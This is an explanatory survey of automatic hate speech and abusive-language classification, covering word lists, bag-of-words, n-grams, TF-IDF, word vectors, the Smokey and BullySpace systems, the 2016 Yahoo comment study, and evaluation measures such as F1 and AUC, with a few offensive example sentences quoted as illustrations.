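# Hate speech classification from word lists and bag-of-words to contextual encoders

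## The task, the measures and the older ways of representing text

Hate speech classification is the automatic sorting of texts, usually social media posts and comments, by whether they attack or demean people because of a group characteristic such as race, religion or gender. Websites use it to pick out comments for human moderators, and social scientists use it to count abuse in collections too large to read. The earliest system dates from 1997 and used hand-written rules and word lists. In the 2010s researchers turned to classifiers that learn from word counts, and since about 2019 most have built on large pretrained neural networks, the best known being BERT. Reported accuracy rose over this period. It is harder to establish whether the newer systems are also more robust, meaning that they stay accurate on posts that other people collected at another time.

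### Hate speech, offensive language and toxicity

There is no agreed definition of hate speech, but the existing ones share a core. Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher (2025), in *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*, collected twenty definitions from research papers, platform rules, official documents and two chatbots, and broke them down into 14 elements. Four elements appear in almost all of them: a form of communication, a target (a group or an individual), hostile content, and some characteristic of the target's group that motivates the hostility. Without the fourth element, the definition describes offensive language, so on this account hate speech is one kind of offensive language. The survey in *Hateful Person or Hateful Model?* (2025) gave its participants a call to deport all members of a religious group as terrorists as an example of hate speech, and "Stop acting like a bitch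 and grow up already" as an example of language that is only offensive.

Not everyone nests the two categories this way. In *A Systematic Review of Hate Speech Automatic Detection Using Natural Language Processing*, Jahan and Oussalah (2021) mark the sentence "Asylum seekers are not good" as hate speech but not as abusive or offensive, and mark "John Doe is not good person" as both. Some authors use "hate speech" for nearly any abuse. Schmidt and Wiegand (2017) use it as an umbrella term for many kinds of insulting content in *A Survey on Hate Speech Detection using Natural Language Processing*, the standard overview of the field before neural encoders. Their findings therefore also cover cyberbullying and personal insults.

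Toxicity is a third notion, popularized largely by Perspective API, a free scoring service that Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, has run since 2017 and will close at the end of 2026. Its *How it Works* defines toxicity as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" that would probably make someone leave the discussion. This definition does not refer to any group, and it depends on a guess about how readers will behave. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, reviewed 241 papers that use or study the service and found that some report a toxicity score as if it measured hate speech. A swearing match between two football fans can be highly toxic without being hateful. A calm claim that some ethnic group is inferior is hateful, but it would not drive anyone out of a forum where everyone agrees with it, so it would not fit this definition of toxicity there.

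### Learning from labelled posts

A programmer can write a classifier by hand as a set of rules. *Logistic Regression and Text Classification* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) gives the example of a rule that labels a film review positive if the word "love" appears and "don't" does not come before it. Such rules are fragile because language changes and the exceptions interact. The usual alternative is supervised learning. People label a few thousand posts as "hate" or "not hate", and a learning algorithm adjusts the numbers inside a classifier until its answers match those labels as closely as possible. The classifier can then label posts that nobody has read.

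Most of the work that Schmidt and Wiegand surveyed used supervised learning, usually with a support vector machine as the classifier. They knew of no study that compared the learning methods. The systems differed mainly in their representation, the list of numbers (the "features") into which the program converts a post before learning begins. The classifier cannot use any information about the post that the representation leaves out.

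Two sentences show how much it can leave out:

- A: "we do not hate them, they are human"
- B: "they are not human, we do hate them"

A rejects hatred. B denies that some group is human and professes to hate it.

### Word lists and bags of words

The simplest representation is a lexicon count, the number of words in the post that appear on a prepared list. Both sentences score one if the list contains "hate" and zero if it contains only slurs. Lists also wrongly flag ordinary swearing. Schmidt and Wiegand cite a study of Instagram in which a majority of annotators found no hate speech in 48% of the sessions examined, although those sessions reportedly contained a high share of profanity.

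A bag-of-words extends the count to every word in the vocabulary. The example has a vocabulary of eight words, listed here alphabetically: are, do, hate, human, not, them, they, we. Sentences A and B each contain every word once, so both have the vector (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1). The manual of the Python library scikit-learn gives another pair with equal vectors, "This is the first document" and "Is this the first document?". With a realistic vocabulary, the vectors are long and almost all zeros. scikit-learn's *Feature extraction* puts the vocabulary of 10,000 short texts, such as emails, at around 100,000 words, of which each text uses between 100 and 1,000.

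### From features to a score

A linear classifier gives every feature a weight, multiplies each feature by its weight and adds up the results together with a constant, the bias b:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

Logistic regression, the most common linear classifier after the support vector machine in this literature, then squeezes z into a probability between 0 and 1 with the sigmoid function:

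P(hate) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The answer is "hate" if the probability exceeds 0.5, which happens exactly when z is above zero. A linear support vector machine computes the same kind of weighted sum but uses a different training method to set the weights.

Suppose training produces a weight of 1.5 for "hate", 0.5 for "them", −0.5 for "human", zero for the other five words, and a bias of −1. Then z = 1.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 − 1 = 0.5 and the probability is 0.62. The classifier flags both sentences, correctly for B but wrongly for A.

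Better weights would not help, because A and B have the same vector and so always receive the same probability. Logistic regression starts training with all weights at zero and goes through the labelled posts one at a time. After each post, it changes every weight by the learning rate (say 0.1) times the error (the label, 1 or 0, minus the predicted probability) times the value of the feature. If B comes first, with label 1, the prediction is 0.5 and the error is 0.5, so all eight word weights and the bias rise to 0.05. For A, with label 0, z is then 0.45 and the prediction is 0.61, so all nine numbers fall by 0.061, to slightly below zero. However long training on this pair continues, the best it can reach is a probability of 0.5 for each post.

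O'Connor (2024) explains in *Logistic Regression for Text Classification* that a keyword count is also a linear model. It has one weight per word, but a person sets the weights in advance, at one for words on the list and zero for the rest. Many systems feed the count into a trained classifier as one feature among others. Training then determines how much the list matters, but every word on it shares a single weight, so a mild insult counts as much as the worst slur.

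### Pairs of words and pieces of words

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words, and a bigram is a run of two. If the program ignores the comma, each example sentence has seven bigrams. They share "we do", "hate them" and "they are". Only A contains "do not", "not hate", "them they" and "are human". Only B contains "are not", "not human", "human we" and "do hate". The vectors now differ, and the important difference is which word "not" applies to. If the classifier keeps its earlier weights and adds −2 for "not hate" and 1.5 for "not human", sentence A drops to z = −1.5, a probability of 0.18, and B rises to z = 2, a probability of 0.88.

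Bigrams only capture the order of adjacent words, though. In "they are not even human", the bigram "not human" is replaced by "not even" and "even human". A trigram feature would cover "not even human" if that exact phrase occurred in the training posts, but longer phrases are less likely to occur there. Schmidt and Wiegand note the same problem with single words, because posts are short and predictive words have to appear in both the training and the test data.

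Character n-grams are runs of letters instead of words. They were popular because people misspell words, sometimes on purpose to get past a filter. A classifier that counts whole words treats "subhum4n" as a new word, unrelated to "subhuman". But the two spellings share four of the six three-letter runs in "subhuman" (sub, ubh, bhu, hum), so the weights on those four still apply. In the one systematic comparison that Schmidt and Wiegand report, character n-grams predicted hate speech better than word n-grams did. Character n-grams also capture a little word order if the program treats the space as a character. For example, the run "t hu" occurs only in B, where "human" follows "not".

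### Weighting by rarity: TF-IDF

Raw counts give "they" the same standing as "human", although "they" occurs everywhere and tells the classifier little. TF-IDF (term frequency times inverse document frequency) corrects for this. In the version that scikit-learn uses by default, the value of a term t in a document d is

tf-idf(t, d) = tf(t, d) × [ln((1 + n) / (1 + df(t))) + 1]

where tf(t, d) is the number of times the term occurs in the document, n is the number of documents in the collection, and df(t) is the number of documents that contain the term. Take a collection of 1,000 posts in which 400 contain "they" and nine contain "human". One occurrence of "they" is then worth ln(1001/401) + 1, or about 1.9, and one occurrence of "human" is worth ln(1001/10) + 1, about 5.6. As a last step the program divides each vector by its length, so that long posts do not outweigh short ones.

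The formula doesn't include word position, so sentences A and B still have identical representations. Tweets pose another problem because TF-IDF values tend to be noisy in very short texts, where recording only whether a word is present can be more stable, according to the scikit-learn documentation. TF-IDF applies equally well to n-grams and single words, and most of the stronger systems before 2018 used TF-IDF on n-grams or something close to it.

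### Averaged word vectors

All of these methods treat two different words as having nothing in common, so a classifier that has learned a weight for "vermin" has learned nothing about "rats". Static word vectors address this. A program such as word2vec reads a large body of unlabelled text and learns a vector for each word, a short list of generally 50 to 1,000 numbers. As Jurafsky and Martin (2025) explain in *Embeddings*, the program starts with random vectors. It then takes each word with its real neighbours and some randomly drawn words, and adjusts the vectors so that a simple classifier can tell the neighbours from the random words. Words that appear near similar words end up with similar vectors. GloVe reaches a comparable result from a table of how often words occur together, and fastText builds a word's vector from its character n-grams, so even an unknown spelling gets one.

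The vectors are static in that each word has exactly one, whatever the sentence. This is awkward for hate speech, where ordinary words can serve as code. Yin and Zubiaga (2021), in *Towards generalisable hate speech detection*, mention "Skype", "Google" and "banana" as words that some users have given a hateful meaning, which vectors trained on general text do not reflect. (Encoders such as BERT compute a contextual embedding instead, a fresh vector for each word in each sentence.)

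A classifier of posts also needs one vector for the whole post, and the simple way to get it is to average the word vectors. For sentence A, that means adding the vectors for we, do, not, hate, them, they, are and human, and dividing by eight. Sentence B has the same eight vectors in another order, so its average is the same. Averaging therefore helps somewhat with vocabulary but does not recover word order, and a more powerful classifier on top cannot make up for this, because identical inputs produce identical outputs. A network that processes the vectors in sequence can tell the two sentences apart, and several systems from 2017 worked this way. Plain averaging had only limited effect in the work that Schmidt and Wiegand reviewed.

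### What else the systems of 2017 used

Schmidt and Wiegand identified several other kinds of features then in use. Some systems ran a sentiment classifier first, assuming that hateful posts are negative in tone. Others parsed sentences so that a single feature could link an insult to its target group even when other words separated them. Knowledge-based features drew on stored information about the world, such as stereotypes. A few systems also used the author's earlier posts or gender, or the image under which a comment appeared.

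They concluded cautiously that generic features such as bag-of-words or embeddings performed reasonably well across studies. Word lists helped, but usually only in combination with other features. They were reluctant to say much about more elaborate features, since most researchers had tested them on a single dataset, often unpublished and often limited to one kind of abuse. They also gave examples of insults that they doubted any existing method would recognise. One, aimed at a woman's voice, was "Kermit the frog called and he wants his voice back", which contains no word that a list would include and no bigram that would signal abuse.

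### Measuring success when hate is rare

If 50 of 1,000 posts are hateful, a program that labels every post "not hateful" is right about the other 950. Its accuracy is 95%, even though it finds none of the hateful posts.

For this reason researchers report precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged posts that are hateful, and recall is the share of hateful posts that the classifier flags. If a second classifier flags 60 posts and 30 of them are hateful, its precision is 30/60 = 0.50 and its recall is 30/50 = 0.60. It makes 50 mistakes (30 false alarms and 20 misses), the same number as the first program, so its accuracy is also 95%.

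F1 combines the two measures into their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The second classifier's F1 is 0.6/1.1, or 0.55. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of precision and recall, so a classifier cannot get a good F1 by flagging everything. F1 for the "not hate" class is 0.97, since nearly all posts belong to that class and the classifier labels nearly all of them correctly. Macro-F1 is the plain average over the classes, here (0.55 + 0.97)/2 = 0.76. Some papers instead weight each class by its size, which gives 0.95 and has the same problem as accuracy.

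| | Always "no" | Second classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Precision, hate | undefined (nothing flagged) | 0.50 |
| Recall, hate | 0 | 0.60 |
| F1, hate | 0 | 0.55 |
| F1, not hate | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.49 | 0.76 |
| F1 weighted by class size | 0.93 | 0.95 |

Even macro-F1 must be read with care. A classifier that labels every post as not hateful scores 0.49, and one with a respectable-looking 0.76 can still miss two in five hateful posts and be wrong about half the posts it flags.

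The last common measure, AUC, does not require choosing a threshold. It is the area under the curve that plots recall against the false alarm rate (the share of harmless posts that the classifier flags) as the threshold moves from strict to lax. Equivalently, it is the share of pairs of one hateful and one harmless post in which the hateful post has the higher score. The 50 hateful posts and 950 others make 47,500 pairs, so if the hateful post scores higher in 42,750 of them, AUC is 0.90. Ties count half, so a program that gives every post the same score gets 0.50. AUC measures only ranking, so it can be high even when most of the flagged posts are harmless. A classifier with an AUC of about 0.90 might catch 40 of the 50 hateful posts at a false alarm rate of 10%. It would then also flag 95 of the 950 harmless posts, giving a precision of 40/135, or 0.30.

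### Two ways of testing

Researchers compute all these measures on posts that the classifier has not trained on. For in-dataset testing, they set aside part of a labelled collection before training and test on that part. A common variant is ten-fold cross-validation, in which they split the collection into ten parts, train on nine and test on the tenth, repeat this until they have tested on each part once, and average the results. Either way, the training and test posts come from the same source and the same search, and the same annotators labelled them.

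Offensive content of all kinds generally makes up less than 3% of social media posts, according to Yin and Zubiaga, so a random sample would contain very little hate speech to learn from. Dataset builders therefore search for it using lists of slurs or hashtags, or by following users they already know to be hateful. A classifier can do well on such a dataset by learning the search terms, and testing on the held-out part won't reveal this because it came from the same search.

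Cross-dataset testing means training on one collection and testing on another that different people gathered and labelled. Yin and Zubiaga regard it as a more realistic estimate of how a classifier will perform in use. Scores usually drop. The two teams may disagree about what counts as hate, and precision also depends on the share of hateful posts in the collection. If the second classifier above kept the same recall and false alarm rate on a collection with 300 hateful posts in 1,000 instead of 50, its precision would rise from 0.50 to 0.89. It would fall again on a collection where hate is rare.

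The rest comes from the language itself, which the older representations handle poorly. A bag-of-words program ignores any word missing from its training data, according to scikit-learn. A post containing only such words becomes a row of zeros, so its score depends on the bias alone. With the bias of −1 used earlier, every such post, even a hateful one, gets a probability of 0.27 and is classified as harmless.

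## Smokey and BullySpace: rules, word lists and stored stereotypes

The earliest program in this literature, Smokey (Spertus, 1997), did far more than count words. It was designed to detect "flames", as abusive messages were then called. A flame need not target a group, so Smokey detected offensive language in general rather than hate speech. Spertus used comments that readers had sent through feedback forms to three American political websites, choosing controversial sites to get enough flames to study. NewtWatch criticised the Republican politician Newt Gingrich, The Right Side of the Web was a conservative site, and FAIR was a media watch group best known for attacking the accuracy of the radio host Rush Limbaugh.

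Spertus found that searching for obscene words was a poor way to detect flames. Only 12% of the flames contained vulgar words, and more than a third of the messages with such words were not flames, so a filter for them would have had a recall of 0.12 and a precision below 0.67. Some of the harmless vulgar messages abused a person whom both sender and recipient disliked. For example, one reader used an obscene name for Gingrich in a message to NewtWatch, a site critical of him. The same name would have been a flame in a message to The Right Side of the Web.

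### How Smokey turned a message into numbers

Smokey split each message into sentences and used a parser from Microsoft Research to find the grammatical structure of each one. It then applied 47 hand-written rules to the parsed sentence. Each rule returned 1 if it applied and 0 if it didn't, except for one that counted exclamation points. Smokey added up each rule's results across all the sentences, and the 47 totals formed the message's feature vector.

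Many of the rules concerned grammar. Spertus had noticed that "you" followed by a noun phrase tends to be insulting ("you bozos"), with "you guys" as the main exception. Commands also tend to be insulting ("Get lost!"), so one rule detected short imperatives, while others excluded friendly ones such as "have a nice day". Another group of rules recorded whether a negative word such as "idiot" or "lousy" appeared near "you", the site's name, or one of the site's listed "villains", people its readers disliked. Further rules covered condescension ("You have got to be joking") and fixed epithets such as "get a life". Rules for praise and politeness applied only to sentences without obscene words.

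Spertus published how often each rule applied in her 1,222 messages and what share of the sentences it applied to came from flames. About 7% of all the messages were flames.

| Rule | Times it applied | Share in flames |
|---|---|---|
| Negative word near "you" | 19 | 74% |
| "You" plus a noun phrase (not "guys" or "folks") | 30 | 53% |
| Insult specific to the site | 49 | 43% |
| "You guys" | 38 | 21% |
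| Negative word, none of the listed targets nearby | 128 | 20% |
| Negative word and a site "villain" | 40 | 18% |
| Short imperative | 159 | 14% |
| "Keep up the good work" and similar | 112 | 1% |

A bag-of-words model gives "idiotic" the same value whether the writer applies it to the reader or to criticism of Gingrich. Smokey's rules treat these as different features, and the first is about four times as likely as the second to come from a flame. Short imperatives are a weaker sign of a flame than one might expect, partly because of parsing errors. For example, the parser parsed "Just saw our link", where the writer had left out "I", as an instruction to cut a link with a saw.

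### From features to a verdict

Four Microsoft employees, two men and two women, rated each message as "flame", "okay" or "maybe". A message counted as a flame if at least three of them called it one, and as okay if at least three called it okay and nobody called it a flame. All other messages counted as "maybe".

Spertus trained the classifier on 720 messages, of which 58 were flames. It was a decision tree, a series of questions about feature values in which each answer leads to another question or to a verdict. The program that built it, C4.5, searches the training data for the questions that best separate the classes and can then rewrite the tree as if-then rules. C4.5 performs badly when one class is much more common than the others, so Spertus first labeled as okay every message that triggered any of ten friendly rules, such as the one for "keep up the good work". This step removed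 359 of the 574 okay messages, but also 10 of the 58 flames.

C4.5 used only 11 of the 47 features in its final rules. One rule classifies a message as a flame if it has a negative word near "you" and at most one short imperative. In the message "Get lost. You idiotic liberals!", the first sentence scores 1 for a short imperative and 1 for an epithet. The second scores 1 each for a negative word near "you", for "you" plus a noun phrase, and for its exclamation point. The summed scores meet both conditions, so Smokey flags the message.

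### What happened on new messages

Spertus then froze the system and ran it on 502 more messages. Excluding those the raters had disagreed on left a test set of 460. Smokey correctly classified 98% of the okay messages (422 of 432) and 64% of the flames.

The second figure is based on only 28 flames. Smokey caught 18 of them, eight only because Spertus counted its "maybe" answers as flames. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for recall runs from about 46% to 79%. Smokey also flagged ten okay messages, so its precision was 18/28, or 0.64, the same as its recall and F1. Its accuracy was 95.7%, compared with 93.9% for a program that always answers "okay". Smokey improved on an obscenity filter almost entirely in recall, which was about five times as high. Dropping the disputed messages made the test easier than real use would be.

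Linear regression did worse on new messages. Spertus gave it the same 47 features, plus three that recorded which site a message came from, and fitted the weights on part of the first 720 messages. It was very accurate on the part she held back, but on the new messages it correctly classified 97% of the okay ones and only 39% of the flames (11 of 28).

Although the held-back messages were not used to set the weights, they had influenced the features. Whenever the rules missed an insulting adjective in the first 720 messages, Spertus added it to the word lists by hand. The lists therefore covered the insults in the held-back part, but not those in messages that arrived later. The new messages went to the same three sites, so nothing else about the task had changed. The decision tree used the same features and may have had the same problem, but Spertus gives no held-back score for it.

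Smokey missed some flames for reasons that longer word lists would not fix. One put spaces between its letters, as "G E T O V E R I T". Others hid the insult in sarcastic praise, such as a message encouraging a site to continue its efforts because they were "truly benign and pointless". Another flame was an exception to a rule rather than sarcasm. Smokey classified "I'm glad to see that your incessant name calling and whining hasn't stopped" as praise because fewer than 5% of messages with that kind of phrase were flames. Another writer remarked that only cowards hide behind pseudonyms, which is recognizable as an insult only to someone who knows that the recipient used one.

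### Weighted dictionaries and hand-chosen grammar

Later systems balanced hand-built resources and learning differently. For *Offensive Language Detection Using Multi-level Classification* (2010), Razavi, Inkpen and colleagues compiled a dictionary of about 2,700 abusive words and phrases, some with gaps that could match up to three words. They gave each entry a severity weight from 1 to 5, then adjusted the weights on training data. One classifier made an initial prediction from word counts. A second combined that prediction with the number of dictionary matches at each weight, the highest weight and the average weight.

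On 122 held-out messages, the dictionary stage raised accuracy from 91.0% to 96.7%. This was only seven more messages classified correctly, 118 instead of 111. Razavi and colleagues note that their system does not explicitly consider syntax.

Syntax was the main concern of Chen, Zhu and colleagues, in *Detecting Offensive Language in Social Media to Protect Adolescent Online Safety*, published in 2012. They listed 359 strongly and 251 weakly offensive words, worth 1 and 0.5 points. A parser then looked for hand-chosen grammatical relations. If a word for a person, such as "you", was related to the offensive word, the program multiplied the points by 2. If another offensive word was related to it, the factor was 1.5. The score of a sentence is the sum over its offensive words:

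score = Σ (points of the word × its multiplier)

A sentence counted as offensive if it scored 1 or more. "You stupid" scored 0.5 × 2 = 1, while "this game is stupid" stayed at 0.5. A typical false alarm was "fake and stupid", said of a video, which scored 0.75 + 0.75 = 1.5 because each word intensified the other.

On 1,700 YouTube sentences, Chen and colleagues report a precision of 98% and a recall of 94%. These figures are much weaker evidence than they appear, because the paper defines an offensive sentence as one that contains a strongly offensive word, or a weakly offensive word describing another user. The formula computes almost exactly this, so the test mostly measured whether the parser found the right relations. Their "bag-of-words" comparison, which had a recall of 66%, was not a trained classifier either. It flagged a sentence only if it contained both a listed word and a word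 for a person, so it missed insulting commands that left out the "you".

### BullySpace and its stored facts

Rules that look for insulting words miss insults that contain none. In *Common Sense Reasoning for Detection, Prevention, and Mitigation of Cyberbullying* (2012), Dinakar, Jones and colleagues first trained conventional classifiers on YouTube comments, using word counts, a profanity list and similar features. The most accurate classified about 68% to 80% of the test comments correctly, depending on the topic. They handled open abuse well but missed remarks such as "they make beautiful girls, especially the one in the green top", posted under a video of boys performing a school sketch. Recognizing the insult requires knowing that people associate such tops with girls.

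Dinakar and colleagues took this kind of knowledge from ConceptNet, a database built largely from everyday statements that volunteers had been entering online since 1999. It stores them as assertions, each linking two concepts by one of 21 relations, as in "a skirt is a form of female attire". The researchers added more than 200 assertions about gender stereotypes, which they wrote after reading bullying messages from Formspring, a social network popular with teenagers. They called the combined database BullySpace. They stressed that they did not endorse the stereotypes and stored them only to detect their use.

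BullySpace stores five assertions for the Formspring message "put on a wig and lipstick and be who you really are": girls use lipstick, girls use makeup, girls use wigs, lipstick is part of makeup, and men use toupees.

The program stores such facts as a matrix with a row for each concept and a column for each property. A cell holds a positive value if the property applies, a negative value if it does not, and zero if nothing is known. With the columns "used by girls", "used by men" and "part of makeup", the row for lipstick is (1, 0, 1), the row for wig is (1, 0, 0) and the row for toupee is (0, 1, 0). The similarity of two concepts is the dot product of their rows, which is the sum of the products of matching cells. Lipstick and wig have a similarity of 1. Wig and toupee have a similarity of 0 on these facts alone, even though the objects are very similar.

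ConceptNet is far larger than the added list, so the researchers gave the stereotypes double weight when they merged the two matrices. They then compressed the result A by singular value decomposition, which factors it into three matrices, and kept only the 100 strongest components:

A ≈ U₁₀₀ Σ₁₀₀ V₁₀₀ᵀ

Compression fills gaps in the stored facts by making concepts with similar properties more alike. For example, the merged database associated mascara with girls, although the researchers had entered only makeup.

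To score the message, the program drops common words such as "on" and "and" and keeps the concepts that have a row in the matrix, here "wig" and "lipstick". It compares each with four reference concepts (good, bad, boy and girl) and scales the results. Both words are close to "girl". For a related message, "why did you stop wearing makeup?", the scores were 60.7% for girl and 32.2% for boy.

These scores alone do not establish whether a message is an insult. The wig message is an insult if the sender aims it at a straight boy to cast doubt on his sexuality, but it may be a harmless joke between openly gay friends. Schmidt and Wiegand describe the signal of hate as similarity to both "bad" and the gender opposite to the addressee's. An example from Dinakar and colleagues fits only half of this description. They point out that "Hey Brandon, you look gorgeous today. What beauty salon did you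 visit?" contains a positive word and would mislead a program that looked for negative ones. Only the mismatch between the name and the score for "girl" makes the message suspicious, and someone has to supply the addressee's gender.

### A test of the scores, not of detection

For the evaluation, three annotators searched the Formspring data for messages that attacked or speculated about someone's sexuality without using profanity. They found 61, and 50 of these became the test set. The program scored each message for "girl" and "boy", and the same annotators said whether they agreed with the scores. *Common Sense Reasoning for Detection, Prevention, and Mitigation of Cyberbullying (Extended Abstract)*, a short version of the paper published by Dinakar, Picard and Lieberman in 2015, reports that the annotators agreed with the scores for 35, 38 and 34 of the 50 messages, or 71% on average.

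This is weak evidence of how well BullySpace detects bullying. Users or moderators had already flagged all 50 messages, so the test included no harmless ones that could reveal false alarms, and the program made no yes-or-no decisions. The messages also came from the same Formspring collection that the researchers had read when they wrote the assertions. Smokey's held-back messages had the same weakness, but Spertus later collected a fresh set for a second test, which BullySpace never had. This experiment therefore cannot support the 2012 paper's closing claim of "accuracies approaching 80%" in identifying potential bullying.

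In one disagreement, the program scored the message "George Michael or Elton John?" very high for "boy" because both singers are men, while all three annotators understood it as a taunt because both were openly gay. Neither "boy" nor "girl" could represent this meaning, so the program would have needed another reference concept as well as more facts.

### The handwork for every new site and group

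Using Smokey on another website meant writing new lists of that site's villains, its names and the insults specific to its readers. "Slick Willy", a nickname for Bill Clinton, was probably insulting to the people who ran NewtWatch, but it would not have offended those who ran the conservative site. Site-specific insults appear in two of the five learned rules for flames, and both rules for okay messages require that there be none. Without a list of these insults, that feature would always be zero, and Smokey would be more likely to label messages "okay".

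BullySpace covered a single kind of bullying. For taunts about body weight, Dinakar and colleagues suggested a reference concept, "fat", that would be closer to cheeseburgers than to salads. Someone would have had to enter these stereotypes by hand. In 2017, Schmidt and Wiegand knew of no other attempt to detect hate speech with a knowledge base, and they suspected that the amount of manual coding was the reason.

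Word lists were easier to extend. The survey *Tackling Online Abuse* (2019) reports that Wiegand and colleagues labelled a base list of negative expressions, a third of them abusive, and trained a classifier to find more abusive ones. According to *Confronting Abusive Language Online* (2020), the resulting lexicon also worked on kinds of posts not used in training. By then, however, researchers mainly used lexicons to find posts to label.

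Lists also go out of date, because ordinary words such as "snowflake" become insults while keeping their old meaning. A program that only matches words cannot determine which meaning a writer intended. In *HALTT*, Franzese, Benamara and colleagues (2026) merged nine well-known lists into 21,263 raw entries. After they removed plurals, very short words and words without a usable Wiktionary entry, 6,696 remained. Of these, 2,503 had both an offensive and a neutral sense and met the limits on frequency and number of meanings.

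Researchers have since combined stored facts with encoders. *A Group-Specific Approach to NLP for Hate Speech Detection* (2023) describes adding entries from a knowledge graph about antisemitism to the input of DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. There was too little data to conclude firmly whether this helped. Brook and Markov (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection*, used a larger set of 21,480 tweets from the accounts of known hate groups. Most of the hateful tweets were only implicitly hateful. An encoder-based classifier without added knowledge reached a macro-F1 of 0.72 on held-out tweets. ConceptNet vectors raised this to 0.74, and background notes that a language model wrote for each tweet raised it to 0.75. On the harder task of naming the type of implicit hate, ConceptNet lowered the score from 0.51 to 0.50, while the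 notes raised it to 0.53.

The notes required no hand-written assertions, but they caused new errors. For example, one user warned in a tweet that becoming a "groyper", a follower of a far-right movement, ruins people's lives. The classifier correctly labelled the tweet as not hateful without a note, but labelled it hateful when given a note explaining what groypers believe.

Smokey's combination of hand-written questions and a learned decision tree has also returned. *xList-Hate* (2026), by Girón, Miralles and colleagues, uses a language model to answer ten yes-or-no questions about a post, such as whether it targets a protected group, and a decision tree to turn the answers into a verdict. The questions are general, and the language model replaces Smokey's parser and site-specific lists. The system scored lower than fine-tuned models on held-out data from the training dataset. Its performance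 was steadier when the dataset changed, but it matched or beat the fine-tuned models' scores there only for some training sets and models.

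## The Yahoo comment classifier of 2016: word lists against n-grams

*Abusive Language Detection in Online User Content* (Nobata, Tetreault and colleagues, 2016), a paper from Yahoo, provides the best direct comparison of the feature types that Schmidt and Wiegand surveyed. It tests most of them on the same comments.

### The comments and the raters

Readers of Yahoo Finance and Yahoo News wrote the comments, and Yahoo employees labelled them abusive or clean. "Abusive" covered hate speech, profanity (including sexual remarks) and derogatory language, which meant any other attack on a person or group. The classifier only had to separate abusive comments from clean ones, so its scores measure how well it detected abuse in general, not hate speech in particular.

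To learn how far people agree on these labels, Nobata and colleagues had three trained raters label several thousand comments from March and April 2015. They also paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, two cents a comment for the same job. On abusive versus clean, the trained raters agreed 92% of the time and the crowd workers 87%. The gap is much wider in Fleiss's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

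κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa was 0.84 for the trained raters and 0.40 for the crowd. These figures imply chance agreement of about 0.50 for the raters and 0.78 for the crowd. Chance agreement would be 0.78 if the crowd workers chose one label about 87% of the time. People who nearly always choose the same label will often agree, even if they give the other label to different comments.

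Both groups agreed less on the kind of abuse, with kappa falling to 0.46 for the trained raters and 0.21 for the crowd. A classifier for hate speech alone would therefore have had to learn from much less reliable labels.

The researchers also reused 951,736 Yahoo Finance comments, 5.9% of them abusive, that Djuric, Zhou and colleagues had collected for *Hate Speech Detection with Comment Embeddings* (2015). This allowed a direct comparison with the earlier system.

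### One model, many features

Every test used the regression model in the open-source package Vowpal Wabbit. This linear classifier maps each feature's name to one of 2²⁸ positions (about 268 million) in a table of weights. It doesn't store a dictionary of features, so a model with a huge number of n-grams still fits in memory.

The n-gram features were single words, word pairs, and runs of three to five characters, including spaces. The "linguistic" features were simple counts, such as the number of capital letters, web addresses, polite words, words missing from an English dictionary, and words on a blacklist. Syntactic features came from a parser. The last group of features consisted of word and comment vectors.

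Nobata and colleagues trained on 80% of the Finance or News comments and tested on the other 20%. For the 2015 collection they used five-fold cross-validation, as Djuric and colleagues had done.

| Features | Finance, F1 | News, F1 | 2015 collection, F1 | 2015 collection, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list, plain lookup | 0.539 | 0.522 | 0.537 | – |
| Word list, learned weights | 0.656 | 0.669 | 0.595 | 0.760 |
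| Linguistic counts | 0.558 | 0.601 | 0.512 | 0.646 |
| Words and word pairs | 0.722 | 0.740 | 0.741 | 0.853 |
| Character n-grams | 0.726 | 0.769 | 0.774 | 0.904 |
| Syntactic | 0.689 | 0.748 | 0.651 | 0.790 |
| Averaged word vectors, trained on news text | 0.602 | 0.649 | 0.631 | 0.785 |
| Averaged word vectors, trained on comments | 0.653 | 0.698 | 0.671 | 0.841 |
| Comment vectors | 0.680 | 0.758 | 0.672 | 0.852 |
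| All features | 0.795 | 0.817 | 0.783 | 0.906 |

### What learned weights do for a list

The plain lookup flags any comment that contains a listed word. The trained version learns a separate weight for each listed word. On the 2015 collection, this raised precision from 0.52 to 0.66, while recall fell from 0.56 to 0.54. The weights therefore mostly prevented false alarms, by discounting listed words that often appear in harmless comments.

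The word lists could not detect abuse that contained no listed word, and both versions missed nearly half of the abusive comments. Using all the words and word pairs in the comments as features raised recall to 0.77. The classifier could now learn abusive vocabulary from the training data that nobody had listed.

### Characters against words

Character n-grams were the best single feature type on all three sets, although on Finance they beat words by only 0.004. On the 2015 collection, most of their advantage was in recall, 0.82 against 0.77.

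Mehdad and Tetreault (2016), in *Do Characters Abuse More Than Words?*, examined this advantage on the same collection. They calculated how typical of abuse each n-gram g is:

r(g) = ln(average count of g in abusive comments / average count of g in clean comments)

If an n-gram is 20 times as frequent in abusive comments as in other comments, its r(g) is ln 20, or about 3. If it is equally frequent in both, its r(g) is 0. A comment's vector contains r(g) for every n-gram that occurs in the comment and 0 for the rest. A support vector machine learns from these vectors. With runs of one to five words, the method had a precision of 0.84 and a recall of 0.60. With runs of one to five characters, precision was almost the same at 0.83, but recall rose to 0.72, which raised F1 from 0.70 to 0.77.

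Mehdad and Tetreault read the comments on which the two versions differed and found that character n-grams did best where writers had disguised or misspelled words. One of their examples is "ki11 yrslef a$$hole". Like "subhum4n", "a$$hole" still shares some three-character runs with its usual spelling, but "yrslef" shares none with "yourself". Character n-grams help with such a spelling only if similar misspellings occur in the training data.

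They present the character version as better than the full feature set of Nobata and colleagues, but only its AUC was higher (0.92 against 0.91). Its F1 was slightly lower (0.77 against 0.78). This is still a strong result for a method that needs no parser, word list or word vectors.

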